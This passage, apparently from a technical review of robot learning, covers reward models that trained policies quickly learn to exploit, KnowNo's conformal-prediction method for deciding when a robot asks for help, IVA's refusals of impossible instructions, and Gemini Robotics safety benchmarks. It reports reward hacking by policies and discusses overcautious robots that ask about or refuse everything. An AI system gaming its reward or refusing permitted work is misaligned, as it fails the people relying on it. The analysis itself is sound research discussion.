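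The method can only correct errors that show up in its clips, and these all come from people or programs doing the right task. In a set of clips for the middle drawer, the upper drawer never opens. A wording could therefore get a perfect score on those clips and still allow opening the upper drawer to count as success.

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained on rewards from leading general-purpose models quickly learned to exploit those models' perceptual errors. Their own reward model, SOLE-R1, scores progress from −100 to 100. Before each score, it briefly explains what has changed since the previous moment, whether the change helps, and what remains to be done. To teach it what failure looks like, they inserted random movements into simulated demonstrations and played parts of real videos backwards.

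With SOLE-R1 as the only reward, robots that began with random movements learned 24 of 40 tasks that were new to it. They learned fewer than 10 with each of the other reward models, including Robometer. Schroeder and colleagues also report that SOLE-R1 was much harder for policies to exploit. This resistance may not extend to the drawer tasks, because random movements and reversed videos show the robot doing the task badly rather than doing it well to the wrong object. But SOLE-R1 also trained on more than a million questions about where objects are in relation to one another, which is the kind of knowledge needed to identify the middle drawer. Luo and colleagues, who did not test SOLE-R1, recommend training reward models on examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

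## Instructions that are ambiguous, impossible or unsafe: KnowNo and Gemini Robotics

A robot can do exactly what an instruction says and still not do what the person meant. "Place the bowl in the microwave" is ambiguous if there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, and microwaving the metal one could start a fire. If there is no bowl, the robot can't carry out the instruction. If the person asks for the metal bowl, the instruction is clear, but the robot shouldn't follow it.

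### KnowNo: asking which bowl

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use the microwave request as an example of when a robot should ask. In their system, KnowNo, a language model chooses the robot's next step, as in SayCan. Unlike SayCan, which always carries out the highest-scoring step, KnowNo can ask a person to choose.

The language model receives a text description of the scene and writes four possible next steps. A program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles them and asks the model for the letter of the correct one. The probabilities of the five letters are the scores. Scoring whole sentences worked less well, because a sentence's probability depends on its length. When an instruction contained a vague number, such as "a few blocks", the robot asked for help every time with sentence scores and 79% of the time with letter scores.

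Language models are often confident and wrong, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that the option is correct 60% of the time. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the threshold by looking at how the model scored correct answers in the past. For each test, Ren and colleagues collected 400 situations in which they knew what the person wanted. If $f_i$ is the probability the model gave to the correct option in situation $i$, the method computes

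$$\kappa_i=1-f_i,\qquad \hat q=\text{the }k\text{-th smallest }\kappa_i,\qquad k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$$

where $N$ is the number of situations and $\epsilon$ is the share of failures the user will accept. The brackets mean rounding up. In a new situation, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$.

For $N=400$ and $\epsilon=0.15$, $k$ is $401\times0.85$ rounded up, or 341. In other words, one ranks the 400 correct answers from the highest probability to the lowest and uses the 341st as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.22, and the model scores the options for the bowl like this (all these scores are invented):

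| Option | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.31 | Yes |
| Put both bowls in the microwave | 0.09 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.07 | No |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.05 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the first option had scored 0.93, only that option would have remained and the robot would have acted without asking. If the user accepts fewer failures, the threshold drops and the robot asks more questions. For a user who accepts only 5% failures, the threshold is the score of the 381st answer. If that score is 0.08, KnowNo also keeps the option with both bowls.

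### What the guarantee covers

If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 401. The probability that it reaches the threshold is then at least 341/401, just over 85%, however poor the model's scores are. KnowNo still reached its target with GPT-3.5, which strongly favoured options D and E, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with the main model, PaLM 2.

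The 85% is an average over all the sets of 400 situations that Ren and colleagues might have drawn. They calibrate more strictly to be 99% sure of reaching it with the set they actually had, which here means using roughly the 357th answer. For plans with several steps, they rank situations by the lowest score that any correct step received, so the guarantee applies to the whole plan.

When KnowNo asks for help, the person picks the right option if it is there and stops the robot if it isn't, so the plan fails only when the right option is missing. The task itself succeeds as often as the plan only if the person answers correctly, the description matches the scene, and the arm can do what the plan requires.

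The assumption that new situations resemble those used for calibration is the hardest to meet outside a laboratory. A robot calibrated in an office kitchen has no guarantee in a workshop, and it can lose its guarantee in the same kitchen if people start asking for different things. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the overall success rate, not the rate for any particular kind of request. If 5% of requests involve the microwave, the robot could get every one of them wrong and still succeed 85% of the time overall.

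In one example from the paper, the instruction was to put the soda in the drawer, and there were two drawers. KnowNo kept only the option with the top drawer, so the robot didn't ask which drawer was meant. The person did mean the top one, but Ren and colleagues point out that the language model is biased towards top drawers. So a single remaining option doesn't prove that the request was clear.

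### How often the robot asked

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a robot that never asks and with a simpler rule, which adds options in order of probability until their total passes a chosen level. They adjusted the simpler rule to produce as many correct plans as KnowNo, so that the comparison shows which method needs less help. The results on real robots were:

| Test and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Trials with a question |
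|---|---|---|---|
| Office kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Office kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Office kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |

The target success rates were 85% in the kitchen and 75% for sorting food, where the robot had to work out which foods a person liked from a few examples. KnowNo's plans met both targets, but the robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks because it carried out about 86% of its actions successfully.

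Per 100 kitchen requests, KnowNo asked for help 67 times and produced 25 more correct plans than the robot that never asked, or 2.7 questions for each additional correct plan. Many of the requests were ambiguous by design, so a robot in an ordinary kitchen might ask less often. In simulation, KnowNo asked for help 18% of the time when the instruction used an unusual word for an object or colour, and 69% of the time when it didn't specify which side of something to put an object on.

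KnowNo is now mainly of historical interest because its language model received no camera images and took the robot's abilities for granted. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a vision-language model that judges the predicted outcomes of several movements proposed by a robot policy. If the policy lacks the skill, all of these outcomes are bad, and an uncalibrated model may pick one anyway. Asking the person wouldn't help in that case, because the robot needs more training. *CoFineLLM* (2025) instead fine-tunes the language model so that conformal prediction leaves fewer options, and reports that the robot needs help less often than with earlier methods.

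Robots with better models still need to ask clarifying questions. According to *CLARA* (2026), large vision-language models overestimate how well they have understood a vague command unless something prompts them to ask. The paper's method for making them ask has not yet been run on a moving robot.

### Requests for things that aren't there

KnowNo's fifth option gives it some protection against impossible requests. A VLA normally has none, because it outputs a movement whatever the instruction. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, for example, a VLA reached for the salad dressing even though it was missing.

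Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Do What?*, trained a VLA to object. Their method, Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA), starts from LLARVA, a model that writes its actions as tokens and can therefore also write a sentence. They took simulated demonstrations of nine tasks, 800 per task, and replaced some of the instructions with impossible ones of two kinds:

- Some name a plausible object that is absent, such as "close the blue safe" in a scene with a jar. The model learns to answer that it can't see a safe and to ask whether the person means the jar. About 65% of the demonstrations contain such instructions, in a tenth of their steps.
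- Others are absurd, such as "open the top elephant". The model learns to say that it can't find an elephant and to stop. About 20% of the demonstrations contain these.

The rest of the training is ordinary behaviour cloning, so the model learns to predict the refusal just as it learns to predict a movement.

In 25 trials per task, IVA detected every plausible but absent object. It also detected all the absurd requests on seven tasks and 80% of them on the other two, while LLARVA never objected to anything. On possible instructions, IVA succeeded 42.7% of the time and LLARVA 38.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. Learning to refuse therefore didn't noticeably harm the robot's other skills. (The abstract in the conference's record of *Do What?* gives smaller gains than the paper itself, but the paper's detailed results support the larger ones.)

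LLARVA was never trained to refuse, so its score of zero is a weak baseline. The paper's overall success rate also needs careful reading, because it averages the scores on impossible and possible instructions. On the jar task, IVA scored 50% overall without closing a single jar. A robot that named the right object each time and never moved would also score 50%, well above LLARVA's average of 19%.

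*ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by testing each policy on matched pairs of instructions, one possible and one in conflict with the scene, from the same starting position. Standing still after the impossible instruction counts as evidence of refusal only if the robot can complete the possible one. By that standard, IVA's results on the jar task show that it can detect a false instruction but not that it can withhold a skill.

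It is also unclear how IVA recognizes an impossible instruction. It could look for a safe and fail to find one, or it could use a visual shortcut, recognizing the scene as the one for closing jars and rejecting any instruction that names another object. Putting a safe next to the jar and asking for the safe would test this, because a robot that relied on the shortcut would still answer that there is no safe. The scenes in the experiments had few other objects, and Hsieh and colleagues haven't tested IVA on a real robot.

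An object that seems to be missing may just be out of view. In *VLN-NF* (2026), a test for robots that move through rooms, the robot has to explore the area named in the instruction before it reports that the object isn't there. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) lists other reasons not to act besides absent objects. An instruction may contradict itself, break physical limits, need abilities the robot lacks, or ask for something already done, such as closing a closed drawer.

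### Who refuses in Gemini Robotics 2

If someone asks the robot to put the metal bowl in the microwave, neither method helps, because the instruction has only one meaning and the bowl is there. The robot has to know that metal shouldn't go in a microwave.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, leaves such judgements to a separate model. According to Parada, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning") is a vision-language model that talks to people, watches the room and plans the steps. It can call a VLA as a tool, much as a chatbot can call a search engine, giving it an instruction for each step that the VLA turns into motor commands. ER 2 should therefore refuse the metal bowl, or ask about it, before the arm moves.

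The division also makes up for a limitation of the VLA version that runs on the robot's own computer, which can't ask questions because it outputs only numbers for the motors. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), recommends combining it with a reasoning model for this kind of safety, low-level controllers that prevent collisions and limit force, and hardware safety mechanisms.

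A sound decision by ER 2 is of little use if the VLA then does something else. In DeepMind's own tests on two robots that were new to it, the on-device VLA reached success rates of 53.3% and 75.6% after some training on each. So ER 2 also has to check the result, and it does this from video. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report two measures:

| What ER 2 has to judge | Result |
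|---|---|
| Which fifth of the task the robot has reached (0–20%, 20–40% and so on) | 57.4% correct |
| The moment at which a critical event happens | 91.3% correct, 0.96 seconds off on average |

Random guessing would score 20% on the first measure. Larger mistakes on it matter more, so confusing 50% with 65% is less serious than taking a half-finished task for a finished one. On the second measure, an average error of 0.96 seconds is fine for detecting that a drawer has closed, but when coffee is filling a cup at 40 ml per second, it means pouring nearly 40 ml too much or too little.

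ER 2 also judges success and failure from video instead of still pictures, which should help it detect a spill or slip during a task. Hansen and Xu give no separate figure for wrong-object failures, such as a VLA picking up the metal bowl when ER 2's instruction specified the plastic one. These failures would be worth measuring, since they were the weak point of the reward models in CriticHack.

### What the ASIMOV benchmarks test

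Google DeepMind measures safety judgement with a series of benchmarks named after Isaac Asimov. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first, which consists of questions about texts and images, some drawn from real injury reports. *Gemini Robotics* explains that the score is the share of yes-or-no answers that match people's judgements of what is safe.

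The same work also tested giving models a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. One list written by a model led to 68.7% agreement with people's judgements, and agreement rose to 80.6% after a program amended the rules.

ASIMOV-2.0, released with *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), covers more unusual injuries and adds generated videos, questions about how severe a danger is, and tasks with physical constraints, such as limits on what a given robot may do. These are still mostly tests of knowledge. A model can correctly answer that metal is dangerous in a microwave and still send the VLA the instruction "put the metal bowl in" midway through a ten-step plan.

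The newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, is closer to that situation. According to Parada, it tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to the VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person to step in when it is uncertain, so it covers all three problems with the bowl. Parada's announcement gives no scores and refers readers to a separate safety report.

Hansen and Xu say that ER 2 follows safety constraints and detects nearby people better than its predecessor and other leading models. In one test, ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and resumed work once the area was clear.

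Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport, where a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death, injury or damage to property. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, published before the release, said that the ability to stop for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a factory that needs a robot to do this still needs a certified sensor.

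All these results come from DeepMind. The trade site Humanoid.guide notes in *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* that the release includes no independent test results. Outsiders can test ER 2, which is publicly available, but only selected partners have access to the VLAs. The RoboReward experiments tested an older version, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, independently and found that its judgements produced much less successful robots than a person's did. That is weak evidence about ER 2, but it shows why outside tests are useful.

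### The price of a question

A robot that asks about everything or refuses everything is very safe but useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' inverse reward design method could be similarly overcautious.

Whether to ask should depend on what a mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot's best guess is wrong, $L$ the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and $c$ the cost of a question. Asking is worthwhile if

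$$p\,L>c$$

Suppose asking a question carries a penalty of 1 and the answer removes all doubt about what the person wants. The robot should then ask only when its chance of a mistake is above 50% if bringing the wrong soda carries a penalty of 2, but whenever that chance is above 0.1% if microwaving the wrong bowl carries a penalty of 1,000.

KnowNo has one failure rate for all requests, so the wrong soda counts as much as the wrong bowl. A user could calibrate it separately for dangerous requests with $\epsilon=0.001$, but because $k$ can't exceed $N$, this would require at least 999 examples of such requests. Labelling them would take about four hours at the speed Ren and colleagues report, but finding 999 dangerous requests that resemble real ones would be much harder.

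Questions probably also become more burdensome the more the robot asks. Someone interrupted thirty times in a day may pick the first option without reading it. KnowNo's guarantee assumes correct answers, so it would no longer hold. This is a good reason to prefer methods such as CoFineLLM, which need fewer questions for the same success rate, over simply lowering $\epsilon$.

*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that safety filters that block a dangerous action also stop the task. They do badly when the instruction is harmless and the danger comes from the scene. Suppose someone asks a robot to bring a pan from the stove, and a towel is lying next to the lit burner. If the robot refuses, the towel stays by the burner. The person would want the robot to move the towel, turn off the burner and then bring the pan, although the instruction mentions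 neither the towel nor the burner.
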